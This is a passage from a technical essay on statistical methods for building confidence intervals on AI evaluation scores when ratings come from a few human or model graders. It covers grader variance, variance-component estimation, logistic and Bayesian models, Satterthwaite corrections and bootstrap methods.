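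Vendors also retire their models, which limits both fixed and random claims. A fixed claim is about one exact version of a judge, so nobody can repeat the measurement once the vendor withdraws that version. Many papers don't identify the version at all. Anand's automated audit found that 38.8% of papers comparing systems with a model judge identified the version, although a person who recoded 30 papers by a more generous standard found 73%, against the program's 53%. A random claim doesn't depend on any one version, but Anand acknowledges that results for today's judges don't show how the same benchmark will perform with their successors.

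A fixed claim has a further weakness if the developer chooses the judge after seeing the results. Messing simulated a developer who tries ten configurations and reports the most favourable score. With variances taken from the safety data, this improved the expected result by 0.06 on a scale from 0 to 1. The interval for a fixed grader does not account for this selection, because it is calculated for the chosen grader alone.

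The fixed analysis is right if the evaluator names the grader and its version in advance and the reader cares about that grader's verdict. For example, a company might want to know how often its own content filter will flag a new model's answers. Messing's objection shows that the population of judges is hard to define, but leaving σ²_g out of a general claim about harmfulness still means assuming that all acceptable judges are equally severe. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found large differences in leniency between judge models, which make that assumption very hard to believe.

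### Judges from the same family

Dividing σ²_g by n_g assumes that each grader is an independent draw. Models from one vendor often share training data and methods, so a second model from the same family may add little. Anand tested this with five open-weight judges that scored the same material. The judges disagreed 2.17 times more across model families than within them after adjusting for differences in how they use the scale, and 2.92 times more without the adjustment.

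The ratio is a rough estimate because five judges make only ten pairs, and one family had a single model and so supplied no within-family pair. The direction is plausible, though, and a more extreme case is consistent with it. When Anand ran the same model through two providers, the two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as distinct current models did, so a panel made up of one model run through several providers is close to a single judge.

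To see what this does to an interval, split the grader variance into a part between families, σ²_f, and a part between models within a family, σ²_m. A panel with n_f families and n_m models from each has a grader term of

σ²_f/n_f + σ²_m/(n_f n_m)

If Anand's ratio applies to variances and also holds for general severity, which Anand did not test, then σ²_f is 1.17 times σ²_m, or 54% of the total.

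| Panel of four judges | Grader term, as a share of σ²_g | Equivalent number of independent judges |
|---|---|---|
| Four families, one model each | 0.25 | 4.0 |
| Two families, two models each | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| One family, four models | 0.65 | 1.5 |

The evaluator with four models from one family also cannot detect the problem, because the spread among those models reflects only σ²_m. The estimated grader term would be 0.46/4, or about 0.12, of σ²_g when it should be 0.65, so the standard error due to graders would be too small by a factor of about 2.4. Mixing families avoids this, but Anand found that it did not reduce the number of judges needed. That makes sense if the extra disagreement is real, because the estimate from a mixed panel includes it.

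### A short list of acceptable graders

An evaluator would often accept any grader from a limited set, such as eight models or the 30 annotators a contractor has trained. This case falls between one named grader and an unlimited population. If there are N_g acceptable graders and the evaluator draws n_g of them at random, the only uncertainty about severity comes from the graders left out.

The panel's mean severity differs from the mean of the whole list by

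(1 − n_g/N_g) × (mean of the graders used − mean of the graders left out)

If severities are independent, the second bracket has variance σ²_g/n_g + σ²_g/(N_g − n_g). Multiplying by the square of the first bracket and simplifying gives

grader term = (1 − n_g/N_g) × σ²_g/n_g

Survey statisticians call the first factor the *finite-population correction*. It is 0 when the panel includes everyone on the list (the fixed case) and approaches 1 as the list grows (the random case). The other variance terms don't change, including the item-by-grader interaction, which remains even when every acceptable grader takes part because the items are still a sample.

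In the worked example with 2,000 items and four graders, the length of the list has a large effect:

| Acceptable graders | Correction | Standard error (points) | 95% interval (points either side) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 1.4 | 2.6 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 1.6 | 3.1 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.8 | 3.4 |

The correction reduces grader variance only slightly when an evaluator uses a single grader. With one grader from a list of eight, seven eighths of σ²_g remains.

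Anand does not use this correction, although the universes contain only six and nine judges and every judge scored everything. Using the nine-judge set, Anand calculates that MT-Bench would need 25 judges to reach a conventional standard of reliability. That figure makes sense only if the nine represent a larger population, perhaps including models not yet released. If the nine were the entire universe, the choice of judge would add no error.

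The correction also assumes that the evaluator draws the panel at random. An evaluator who takes the four cheapest models from a list of eight may get four small models that are more lenient than the rest, and the formula would understate the error. Evaluators who use model graders can easily avoid this by listing the acceptable models and versions before collecting any ratings, drawing the panel at random from that list, and publishing the list with the score.

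## Estimating the variance components

The formulas need values for σ²_i, σ²_g and the other variance components, which the worked example assumed. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate them from the variation in a table of ratings, with one row per item and one column per grader. If the table is complete, *analysis of variance* can do this with a few averages and subtractions.

### Mean squares

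A *mean square* is a sum of squared deviations divided by the number of them that can vary freely. Write Ȳ_i for the mean rating of item i, Ȳ_g for the mean rating by grader g, and Ȳ for the overall mean. A table with one rating per cell gives three mean squares, for items, graders and the remainder:

MS_i = n_g × Σ(Ȳ_i − Ȳ)² / (n_i − 1)

MS_g = n_i × Σ(Ȳ_g − Ȳ)² / (n_g − 1)

MS_rem = ΣΣ(Y_ig − Ȳ_i − Ȳ_g + Ȳ)² / ((n_i − 1)(n_g − 1))

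Medical researchers use the same quantities to study agreement between raters, with participants in place of items, as in *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient*.

Suppose the four graders in the running example mark 32, 36, 45 and 47 of the 200 answers as harmful. Their rates are 16%, 18%, 22.5% and 23.5%, with a mean of 20%. The squared deviations from that mean add up to 0.00385, and multiplying by 200 and dividing by 3 gives a grader mean square of 0.26. Suppose also that the mean square is 0.46 for items and 0.06 for the remainder.

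The grader mean square doesn't measure severity alone. Equally strict graders would still report slightly different rates, because each reacts differently to particular answers. A grader's mean rating contains the grader's severity, with variance σ²_g, and the average of n_i individual reactions, with variance σ²_rem/n_i. The item effects are the same for every grader, so they don't add to the spread. Multiplying the sum of the two variances by n_i gives the expected value of MS_g, and the same reasoning works for items:

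expected MS_i = n_g σ²_i + σ²_rem

expected MS_g = n_i σ²_g + σ²_rem

expected MS_rem = σ²_rem

Here σ²_rem is the interaction and the residual together, σ²_ig + σ²_e. These relations are the basis of the whole method, yet medical and psychological articles seldom quote them and usually omit the derivation, according to *Intraclass correlation*, an introduction to the subject. Solving them for the example gives

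σ²_rem = 0.06

σ²_i = (0.46 − 0.06)/4 = 0.10

σ²_g = (0.26 − 0.06)/200 = 0.001

which are the values assumed earlier. The calculation doesn't require ratings that follow a normal distribution, so it works for 0s and 1s too, provided that the items and graders are independent draws.

An evaluator who only wants the variance of the score can skip the components. Substituting the three solutions into the variance formula gives

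variance of the score = (MS_i + MS_g − MS_rem)/(n_i n_g) = (0.46 + 0.26 − 0.06)/800 = 0.000825

The standard error is therefore 2.9 percentage points, as before. The items-only formula amounts to using MS_i alone, which gives a variance of 0.46/800 = 0.000575 and a standard error of 2.4 points. The two variances differ by the grader term, (0.26 − 0.06)/800.

### Repeat ratings and caching

With one rating per cell, the evaluator can't split σ²_rem into interaction and residual. Computing the standard error doesn't require the split, because both parts have the same divisor, but deciding whether to run the graders again does. If the whole 0.06 came from inconsistency, three runs per answer would remove two thirds of its contribution to the variance. If it all came from stable disagreement about particular answers, extra runs wouldn't reduce that contribution.

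Repeats add a fourth mean square, which measures the spread of ratings within each cell and has expected value σ²_e. The interaction mean square then has expected value n_r σ²_ig + σ²_e. For example, if three runs give mean squares of 0.15 for the interaction and 0.015 within cells, the estimate of σ²_e is 0.015 and the estimate of σ²_ig is (0.15 − 0.015)/3, or 0.045, so most of the disagreement in this case is stable across runs.

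Each repeat must be a new response from the judge, however. Anand ran every judge three times to separate the two parts, and initially found almost no inconsistency. The gateway that passed requests to the judge models had been storing responses, and in 99.8% of the repeat cells it returned an exact copy of an earlier one. Anand discovered this only because the logs recorded an identifier for each response. In any study, repeats answered from stored responses will make the judges appear perfectly consistent, whether or not they are.

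Copied ratings do not distort the standard error if the analysis includes an interaction term, since the interaction estimate absorbs the inconsistency. But they make real repeats look useless, which distorts the planning. Setting a model grader's temperature to zero can have a similar effect. The model gives nearly the same rating each time, but Messing points out that this hides the model's uncertainty between possible answers.

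σ²_g can't be estimated from a single grader, however many repeats are run. The documentation for vitals, a tidyverse evaluation package for R, gets this wrong. Its worked example compares three systems on repeated questions, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the only grader. The documentation notes that multiple graders would add another source of variation, but says the analysis can ignore it because there is only one. Ignoring it is justified only if the claim is about this grader's verdicts.

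### Incomplete tables

Ratings often go missing. Human graders run out of time, and some of Anand's judge models returned empty responses because the token limit left room for a score but not for the reasoning before it. An item's average then depends partly on who rated it. If only the two strictest graders saw an answer, it will look more harmful than it is. Missing ratings also mean that the simple relations between mean squares and variance components no longer hold.

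The usual solution is *restricted maximum likelihood* (REML). Maximum likelihood finds the component values that make the observed ratings most probable, assuming the effects are normally distributed. It can use every available rating, but it treats the estimated mean as the true mean, so it tends to underestimate the variances. For instance, if four graders' severities were known exactly, maximum likelihood would divide the sum of their squared deviations by 4 instead of 3, giving an estimate a quarter too low. REML avoids this by using *contrasts*, combinations of ratings in which the overall mean cancels out. In a complete table, it gives the same estimates as the mean squares unless one of those estimates would be negative.

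In R, the function lmer fits the crossed model with the formula

score ~ (1 | item) + (1 | grader)

Each bracketed term specifies a random effect. If graders score the same item more than once, the evaluator can add (1 | item:grader) for the interaction between item and grader. Messing uses the same function but treats the judges as a fixed effect.

REML can compensate for a grader who skipped the most harmful answers if other graders rated them, but not for a model grader that returns no rating exactly when its rating would have been "harmful". The evaluator should therefore check which ratings are missing before relying on the fit.

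Computing time is rarely a problem with a few graders and a few thousand items. For very large, sparse tables, such as millions of votes from thousands of users, the computing time of likelihood methods grows faster than the number of ratings. *Efficient moment calculations for variance components* (2016) instead uses a method that matches observed sums of squares to their expected values, as analysis of variance does, but that also handles incomplete data.

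### Few graders and zero estimates

Subtraction can produce a negative variance estimate. If the grader mean square in the example had been 0.04, the estimate of σ²_g would have been (0.04 − 0.06)/200, or −0.0001. Software that uses REML reports zero instead of a negative variance, usually with a warning about a "singular fit". In either case the grader term disappears, and the resulting interval is close to the items-only one.

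An estimate of zero does not show that the graders are equally strict. The table gives the chance of a zero or negative estimate in the running example, where the true standard deviation of severity is 3.2 percentage points. It also shows the range of values consistent with a grader mean square of 0.26. Both calculations assume that severities are roughly normal.

| Graders | Chance of a zero or negative estimate | 95% range for the standard deviation of severity (points) |
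|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21% | 0.7 to 23 |
| 4 | 12% | 1.1 to 13 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.8 to 6.4 |
| 20 | Below 0.1% | 2.1 to 5.0 |

Four graders are too few to distinguish a panel that nearly agrees from one whose members typically differ by more than ten points. Even the mean square of 0.04, which gives a negative estimate, is consistent with a standard deviation of 5 points. More items make zero estimates rarer, with a chance under 1% for 2,000 items and four graders, but they hardly narrow the range of plausible values because there are still only four grader severities to compare.

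Simulations in other fields have found the same problem. In *Fixed or random?*, which studied grouping variables with few levels, a very high share of fits were singular and the variance estimates were biased. Discarding the singular fits made the bias worse because it left only samples in which the groups happened to differ a lot. *Should I use fixed effects or random effects* found that variance estimates can be biased with fewer than five levels, even when the fixed-effect estimates are not.

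Small pilot studies have this weakness too. Messing tried to predict the error of a large study of political ratings from a 30-item subset. The pilot identified the largest components correctly, but for ratings on a 1-to-5 scale it underestimated the variance of the final score by 25.5%, mainly because several small components were estimated as zero. Messing recommends reporting such zeros openly. An evaluator should also report the upper end of the range, since it shows how much grader variance could have gone undetected.

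### Yes/no ratings

Applying these methods directly to 0s and 1s gives what economists call a *linear probability model*. Its components are in the units of the harmful rate, so they can go directly into the variance formula. But the model assumes that the residual variance is the same everywhere, which is wrong for yes/no ratings. A grader who marks an answer as harmful half the time has a residual variance of 0.25 on that answer, while one who does so 2% of the time has a residual variance of about 0.02. The model can also predict rates below 0% or above 100%. Messing considers it adequate for rates between about 30% and 70%, and recommends checking it against a logistic model outside that range, which includes the many safety evaluations with harmful rates far below 30%.

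A *logistic mixed model* works with log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), which can take any value:

log(p_ig / (1 − p_ig)) = β₀ + u_i + v_g + w_ig

Here p_ig is the probability that grader g marks the answer to item i as harmful. The terms u_i, v_g and w_ig are the item, grader and interaction effects, and β₀ is the log-odds for an average item and grader. Each rating is a Bernoulli draw with probability p_ig, so the model needs no separate residual term.

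The same effect in log-odds can change a probability by very different numbers of percentage points, depending on the baseline probability. *Fitting logistic multilevel models with crossed random effects* (2016) gives the example of a variance of 0.01, or a standard deviation of 0.1. Around a probability of 50%, 95% of the effects lead to probabilities between 45% and 55%. Around 2%, the same effects would lead to probabilities between about 1.6% and 2.4%.

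The coin-toss noise has no variance of its own on the log-odds scale, so to calculate shares, statisticians conventionally assign it the variance of the standard logistic distribution, π²/3, or about 3.29. In Messing's safety data, where 94% of ratings were "safe", the residual's share fell from 28.5% in the linear model to 1.8% in the logistic one, while the interaction's rose to the 87% mentioned earlier. If 3.29 is 1.8% of the total, the interaction has a standard deviation of about 12.6 in log-odds. A shift of that size can take a judge from marking an answer as safe in practically every run to doing so in practically none. The 87% shows that judges rarely change their rating of an answer between runs, but it doesn't mean that the interaction contributes 87% of the error in the harmful rate.

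*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fits a logistic model to 29,923 pass-or-fail results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets a model act as an agent. All its variance components are in log-odds, so anyone calculating the standard error of a success rate would need to convert them first.

Converting β₀ and the ends of its interval back into probabilities gives the rate for a typical item, not the average rate. If β₀ is −3 and the item effects have a standard deviation of 2, the typical item has a 4.7% probability of a harmful answer. The average over all items is 13%, because a minority of items have much higher probabilities. A regulator who asks how often the system gives harmful answers wants the average.

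To get an interval for that average, the evaluator draws a plausible set of values for β₀ and the variance components, using the Bayesian methods below or a bootstrap that simulates new data from the fitted model. The evaluator then simulates many items and graders with those values, converts each combination to a probability and takes the mean. After several thousand repetitions, the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the means form a 95% interval for the rate among graders in general. For a claim about the panel alone, the evaluator uses the actual graders' estimated effects instead of simulating new graders.

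NIST also reports its logistic results as accuracies. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the mixed model gave narrower intervals than simple averaging, but NIST notes that the model requires additional assumptions.

Logistic models with crossed effects are also harder to fit because the likelihood has no simple formula and software has to approximate it. One common approximation, penalised quasi-likelihood, may remain biased even in very large samples. Statisticians proved only recently that full maximum likelihood converges to the right answer for crossed designs, according to *Consistent and Scalable Composite Likelihood Estimation of Probit Models* (2023). The linear components are usually enough for the standard error of a simple harmful rate. A logistic model is more useful when harms are rare, graders have very unequal workloads, or the evaluator wants to adjust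 for features such as answer length.

### Bayesian models

Bayesian methods avoid estimates of exactly zero. Before seeing the data, the evaluator specifies a *prior*, a distribution of plausible values for each parameter, and then combines it with the ratings to get a *posterior* distribution. A 95% *credible interval* contains 95% of the posterior probability. The posterior for σ²_g covers a range of values, so the interval for the score can account for uncertainty about the grader variance. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, published two papers on Bayesian models of this kind in 2025.

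*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) introduced the general framework and its software. Its simplest model treats the answers within each subject area as independent, each with the same probability of being correct. The areas' log-odds come from a normal distribution, and the model estimates its mean and standard deviation. The prior for the mean is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The prior for the standard deviation is the positive half of a normal distribution with scale 0.1.

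Because the areas share a distribution, each area's estimate moves towards the common mean, and it moves further when the area has less data. This is *partial pooling*, and it also applies to graders. In the running example, a grader who seems 8 points stricter than the panel after 20 ratings would get an estimate of roughly 2 points, because random reactions to so few answers could easily produce the rest. If the gap were still 8 points after 200 ratings, the estimate would be about 6 points.

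Luettgau and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 6,768 reasoning questions and 1,257 coding questions. Their statistical model estimated Claude's accuracy at 84% for reasoning (95% interval 83% to 85%) and 47% for coding (44% to 49%). They describe conventional standard errors as much narrower and potentially misleading, but they are comparing 95% intervals with single standard errors. Conventional 95% intervals would be practically the same as the model's, at about 83% to 85% and 44% to 50%. Pooling makes little difference with this much data. It should help more in small samples, such as the paper's agent tests with ten attempts per task. The reasoning and coding example has no grader effect because the questions have known answers.

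Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, added the graders. Their main examples use scores from 1 to 10 and an *ordered logistic* model, which places each answer on a hidden continuous scale and estimates the cutpoints between one score and the next. An answer's position on the scale is a sum of effects:

position = β₀ + grader + system + (grader × system) + item + (grader × item)

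The paper introduces these terms in stages, depending on the question the evaluator wants to answer. They correspond to the main effects and two-way interactions of the crossed model, except that the system-by-item term is missing. A yes/no rating has only one cutpoint, so the model becomes an ordinary logistic one.

In one example with simulated data, human and model graders score two systems' answers to four questions, with 25 answers per question from each system. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, is below zero. In the fitted model, the human graders consistently give higher scores than the model graders, and the grader-by-item effects are close to zero. When Dubois and colleagues remove the graders' main effects and recalculate α from the model, it rises substantially, so much of the low α comes from this consistent difference in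 scoring. An evaluator with this result would need to add graders rather than questions.

In this model, each grader effect has a normal prior with its standard deviation fixed at 1, so the model estimates how strict each grader is but not how much graders vary in general. A second version estimates that variation too. It draws each grader's severity from one distribution for human graders or another for model graders, and estimates the mean and spread of both. This second version is the one to use for claims about graders outside the panel.

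Dubois and colleagues compare how well the two versions predict individual scores. They find little difference, which they expected because the simulated data had no such grouping. When the difference is small, they advise choosing the simpler model unless there is a theoretical reason not to. Generalising to other graders is one such reason. The comparison can favour the simpler model even when σ²_g is large, because predicting another score from a grader already in the data doesn't require knowing how much other graders would differ.

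The choice of prior also matters a great deal with so few graders. The second version of the *Skewed Score* model uses a half-Cauchy prior with scale 1, which gives a 50% chance that the spread between graders exceeds 1 in log-odds. If one grader marks an answer as harmful 20% of the time, a grader stricter by 1 would do so about 40% of the time. The *HiBayES* prior for differences between subject areas is far tighter. Applied to graders, it would put 95% of the probability on a spread below 0.2, and a grader stricter by 0.2 would mark the same answer as harmful only about 23% of the time. The accuracy example had enough data to override that prior, but three or four graders would not provide enough. An evaluator with so few graders should fit the model with both a tight and a wide prior, and report how much the interval changes.

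## Building an interval when there are few graders

An interval needs a multiplier as well as a standard error. The usual multiplier, 1.96, is exact when the standard error is known and close enough when it is estimated from a large sample. In the running example, the item variance is estimated from 200 items, but the grader variance is estimated from only four graders. Their ratings are consistent with a standard deviation of severity anywhere from 1 to 13 percentage points, and much of that uncertainty carries over to any standard error that includes the grader variance.

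### Why 1.96 is too small

An estimated standard error may be too small or too large, and underestimates reduce the interval's coverage more than overestimates increase it. For example, four graders may happen to be similarly strict, but all stricter than most other graders. The estimated grader variance is then low, so the interval is narrow even though the score is far off. If the four happen to differ a lot, the interval is wider than it needs to be.

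*Student's t distribution* corrects for this with a larger multiplier, which depends on the *degrees of freedom*, the number of independent deviations behind the variance estimate. If graders were the only source of error, there would be n_g − 1 degrees of freedom. Assuming severities are roughly normal, the table shows the multiplier that gives 95% coverage in that case and the coverage of an interval that uses 1.96 instead.

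| Graders | Correct multiplier | Coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 81% |
| 4 | 3.2 | 86% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 92% |
| 20 | 2.1 | 94% |

Messing reports a similar shortfall when a factor has few levels, such as three prompt wordings. Intervals built from all the variance components and the multiplier 1.96 then cover the true value 80% to 90% of the time. In one set of simulations with 30 items, three wordings and three judges, coverage was between 89% and 91%. Coverage stayed in that range when Messing made ambiguous items more sensitive to both the wording and the judge, so the small design seems to be the cause. Messing treats judges as fixed, but the arithmetic is the same for any factor with three randomly drawn levels.

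### The Satterthwaite approximation

Items contribute to the error as well, and their variance is well estimated, so n_g − 1 is usually too pessimistic. In the 1940s the statistician Franklin Satterthwaite proposed a compromise that weights each source by its size. The estimated variance of the score is again (MS_i + MS_g − MS_rem)/(n_i n_g). For normal data, a mean square M with d degrees of freedom has a variance of about 2M²/d. Satterthwaite's method finds the single mean square that would be as uncertain as the whole combination, and uses its degrees of freedom:

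df = (MS_i + MS_g − MS_rem)² / [MS_i²/(n_i − 1) + MS_g²/(n_g − 1) + MS_rem²/((n_i − 1)(n_g − 1))]

In the running example the mean squares are 0.46 for items, 0.26 for graders and 0.06 for the remainder:

df = 0.66² / (0.46²/199 + 0.26²/3 + 0.06²/597) = 0.4356/0.0236 ≈ 18

The graders contribute almost all of the denominator. The t multiplier for 18 degrees of freedom is 2.10, and the standard error is 2.87 points, so the interval extends 6.0 points either side of the 20% score. The items-only interval extends 4.7 points, and using the full standard error with a multiplier of 1.96 gives 5.6 points. The correction is modest because items account for most of the variance.

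Suppose the standard deviation of severity is 10 points instead of about 3. The grader variance rises to 0.01 and the grader mean square to 200 × 0.01 + 0.06 = 2.06. The standard error is √(2.46/800), or 5.5 points, and the degrees of freedom fall to 4.3. With a multiplier of 2.71, the interval extends 15 points on either side, from 5% to 35%. The items-only interval still extends 4.7 points on either side.

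Adding items affects the degrees of freedom in the same way as increasing the variation among graders. With 2,000 items and the original severity of about 3 points, the grader mean square is again 2.06 and the degrees of freedom are again 4.3. The half-width of 3.4 points given earlier for this design applies only if the evaluator knows the variance components. If the evaluator has to estimate them, the half-width is 4.8 points, about the same as that of the items-only interval for 200 items.

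The method also works for comparing two systems rated on the same items by the same graders. The evaluator subtracts one system's rating from the other's in every cell and analyses the table of differences. In the earlier comparison with 2,000 items and four graders, the interval's half-width is 3.1 points. It would be 2.4 points with a multiplier of 1.96, and 1.4 points if only item variance were counted.

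The approximation's main weakness is that it calculates the degrees of freedom from the same uncertain mean squares. If the four graders agreed closely, with a grader mean square of 0.04, the formula would give 121 degrees of freedom and a half-width of 4.6 points, slightly less than the items-only interval. Setting negative variance components to zero keeps the interval from being narrower than the items-only one, but doesn't restore the missing grader variance. The method still does fairly well when averaged over many panels. When severities are normal with a standard deviation of 10 points, a numerical calculation gives coverage of about 94%, compared with 89% when the multiplier is 1.96. A more cautious evaluator could use n_g − 1 degrees of freedom throughout, which would widen the two intervals to 9.1 and 17.6 points. Hillis's degrees of freedom, from diagnostic imaging, are another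 alternative.

### Resampling items, graders or both

The *bootstrap* avoids formulas by treating the data as a stand-in for the population. The evaluator draws a new data set from the existing one with replacement, recalculates the score, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the recalculated scores form the interval. In a crossed design, the interval depends on which units the evaluator resamples, such as items or graders.

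To resample items, the evaluator draws 200 items with replacement and keeps all four ratings of each. Every resample contains the same four graders in equal proportions, so their average severity never changes, and this bootstrap reproduces the items-only interval.

To resample graders, the evaluator draws four graders with replacement and keeps all their ratings of the 200 items. This omits the item variance. It also understates the grader variance, because the variance of four observed severities around their own mean is on average three quarters of the population variance. With n_g graders the fraction is (n_g − 1)/n_g, which is one half for two graders.

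Owen's *pigeonhole bootstrap* resamples both:

1. Draw 200 items with replacement.
2. Independently, draw four graders with replacement.
3. Fill in the new table with the original rating for each combination of drawn item and drawn grader.
4. Calculate the mean, and repeat.

If the resample contains grader 2 twice and item 17 three times, grader 2's rating of item 17 appears six times. This copying makes the method overstate the interaction and residual variance by a factor of up to three. The method also understates the grader variance by a quarter, as before, and with few graders the two errors have opposite effects on the standard error. The table gives the expected standard error from each scheme for both versions of the 200-item example.

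| Units resampled | Standard error, severity SD about 3 points | Standard error, severity SD 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual ratings | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Items | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| Graders | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Items and graders | 3.0 | 5.1 |
| Correct value | 2.9 | 5.5 |

The pigeonhole bootstrap interval is slightly too wide in the first case and too narrow in the second, where it extends about 10 points instead of about 15. The interval is the middle 95% of the bootstrap scores, which covers roughly 1.96 standard errors either side. Even where the standard error is about right, this doesn't allow for having only four graders.

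No simple change to the drawing procedure would fix this. McCullagh (2000) proved in *Resampling and exchangeable arrays* that no resampling scheme of this kind can consistently estimate the variance of a mean in crossed data. If a scheme's choice of rows and columns doesn't depend on the ratings, the variance it produces is a sum of squares of the ratings and can't be negative. But the only unbiased estimate that uses squares of the ratings and treats all items alike and all graders alike is (MS_i + MS_g − MS_rem)/(n_i n_g), which is sometimes negative. Large samples don't help, because every consistent estimate of this type can be negative for some data. McCullagh also tried resampling the item effects, grader effects and residuals separately, which gave exactly the same variance as the pigeonhole method.

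The pigeonhole bootstrap is still useful despite the proof. Owen showed that its intervals are only mildly too wide when there are many rows and columns, even if most cells are empty and some raters are more variable than others. Owen used it on 100 million Netflix ratings to check whether customers really give lower ratings on Tuesdays than on Sundays. The gap was only 0.02 stars but about eight times its bootstrap standard deviation. With 17,770 movies and 480,189 customers, the factor (n − 1)/n is practically 1 for both. Owen and Eckles (2011), in *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order*, extended the method to three or more crossed factors, so an evaluator could resample prompt wordings too. *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) recommends the method for experiments where many participants respond to a few items, although the understatement is largest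 when there are few items.

Owen also mentions correcting the pigeonhole bootstrap variance by subtracting twice the variance obtained by resampling individual ratings. This correction suits large, sparse data but fails badly in a complete table with four graders. In the running example, it would reduce the standard error to 2.2 points, below even the items-only value, because it removes item variance that the bootstrap had not overstated.

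### Two-way clustered standard errors

Economists often face the same structure, for example when wages are correlated within states and also within industries. The usual method is due to Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2008), in *Robust Inference with Multi-way Clustering*. (This is Douglas Miller, not the author of *Adding Error Bars to Evals*.) It computes three ordinary clustered variances for the same score and combines them:

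variance = (clustered by item) + (clustered by grader) − (clustered by item-grader pair)

The first term covers pairs of ratings that share an item, and the second covers pairs that share a grader. Both include each rating paired with itself, so the third term removes the double count. Miller's clustered formula for language model evaluations has only one clustering term, so it can't handle a crossed design.

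The method needs no model of the effects. It allows strict graders to be more erratic than lenient ones, and two ratings by the same grader to be correlated in any way. But it requires many graders and many items, because its theory assumes that both numbers grow without limit. It estimates the correlations from the data, which works only if pairs of ratings that share a grader or an item are a small fraction of all pairs. If four graders each give the same number of ratings, a quarter of all pairs share a grader, however many items there are, compared with 1% for 100 graders.

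In the running example, the method gives an expected standard error of about 2.5 points, or 2.6 with the usual small-sample correction, but the correct value is 2.9. The estimate is too low partly because the four graders rated the same items. Item variance therefore doesn't affect the differences between their averages, but the third term subtracts some of it anyway. When severity has a standard deviation of 10 points, the corrected version gives 5.4, and the correct value is 5.5. The evaluator also has to choose a multiplier, and 1.96 is still inadequate.

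With very few clusters, the estimated variance can also be negative. Cameron and colleagues suggest using the larger of the two one-way standard errors instead, a rule of thumb that would keep the result from falling below the items-only value. MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2024), in *Jackknife Inference with Two-Way Clustering*, also found that two-way intervals often perform poorly in finite samples. They propose recalculating the estimate with each cluster left out in turn and using the spread of the results. They also add a procedure that always avoids undefined standard errors. In their simulations of regression models, this approach was often much more accurate. It adds little when an evaluator wants a plain average from a complete table, because leaving out each grader in turn gives the same grader term as the small-sample correction.

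It is hard to say how many clusters are enough. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller describe 5 to 30 clusters as few in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, which covers data with a single clustering factor. Cameron and Miller (2022) warn in *Cluster-Robust Inference* that intervals can be too narrow even with many clusters. Almost every panel of model graders would be at the bottom of the 5-to-30 range or below it.

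### Simulating from the fitted model

Messing's remedy for factors with few levels is the *parametric bootstrap*, which draws new data from a fitted model instead of reusing the old ratings. The evaluator estimates the variance components, then simulates 200 new item effects, four new grader severities and new residuals, and adds them up to form a new table of ratings. Unlike the pigeonhole bootstrap, this doesn't shrink the grader variance, because the severities are new draws from a normal distribution.

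To allow for the uncertainty in the grader variance, the evaluator has to re-estimate the standard error in each simulated table and divide the score's error by it. The 95th percentile of the absolute values of these ratios then replaces 1.96 as the multiplier. In the example with a severity standard deviation of 10 points, the multiplier would be about 2.5, for a half-width of 14 points. Recording only the simulated scores would give the 1.96 interval again, because their spread reproduces the estimated standard error.

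Dividing by a re-estimated standard error is called a *bootstrap-t*, and separate evidence supports it. For a single clustering factor, Cameron, Gelbach and Miller used a version that resamples clusters, which cut false positive rates from 10% to the intended 5%. McCullagh found that the ratio also behaves correctly in large crossed tables, even though the resampled variance does not. Messing states that the parametric bootstrap restores 95% coverage, but the appendix simulation cited in support tests the effect of omitting factors from an analysis and gives no coverage figures for the bootstrap. The parametric bootstrap also can't correct an estimated grader variance of zero, since every simulated grader would then be equally strict.

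### Bayesian intervals

The Bayesian models described earlier need no separate correction because they already average over plausible values of the grader variance. (Messing mentions half-t priors as an option when a variance component would otherwise be estimated at zero.) With four graders, however, the interval's width depends heavily on the prior. The table shows 95% intervals for the two versions of the example, using a half-normal prior on the standard deviation of severity and treating the other variance components as known. A scale of 2 points puts 95% of the prior probability below 4 points, and a scale of 10 puts it below 20.

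| Method | Half-width, severity SD about 3 points | Half-width, severity SD 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian, prior scale 2 points | 5.4 | 7.2 |
| Bayesian, prior scale 10 points | 7.3 | 13 |
| Satterthwaite | 6.0 | 15 |

The tight prior halves the interval in the second case because it treats the large differences between the four graders as mostly chance. That would be reasonable for trained annotators who had agreed closely in many earlier studies, but hard to defend for a new panel of model judges. Vaugrante and Hagendorff saw leniency change by as much as 56 points when they switched models.

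Luettgau and colleagues recommend hierarchical Bayesian models for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points. Pooling helps with so little data, but information about graders outside the panel has to come from the prior.

Their argument about safety thresholds does apply here. They question whether a developer who sets a limit of 25% should treat a model at 24.9% as harmless and one at 25.1% as dangerous. Instead of comparing the score with the limit, they would report the probability that the true harmful rate exceeds the limit. In the running example, where the score is 20%, that probability is about 3% with the tight prior and 8% with the wide one. A regulator who required 95% confidence that the rate was below the limit would pass the model with the tight prior and fail it with the wide one, which is a good reason to publish both results.

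### Which method to use

The right method depends mostly on the number of graders. The table gives half-widths in percentage points for 200 items, using the Satterthwaite approximation and assuming the mean squares equal their expected values.

| Graders | Items only | Severity SD about 3 points | Severity SD 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.5 | No estimate | No estimate |
| 2 | 5.0 | 10.6 | 65 |
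| 3 | 4.8 | 6.9 | 22 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 6.0 | 15 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 4.4 | 4.7 | 6.4 |

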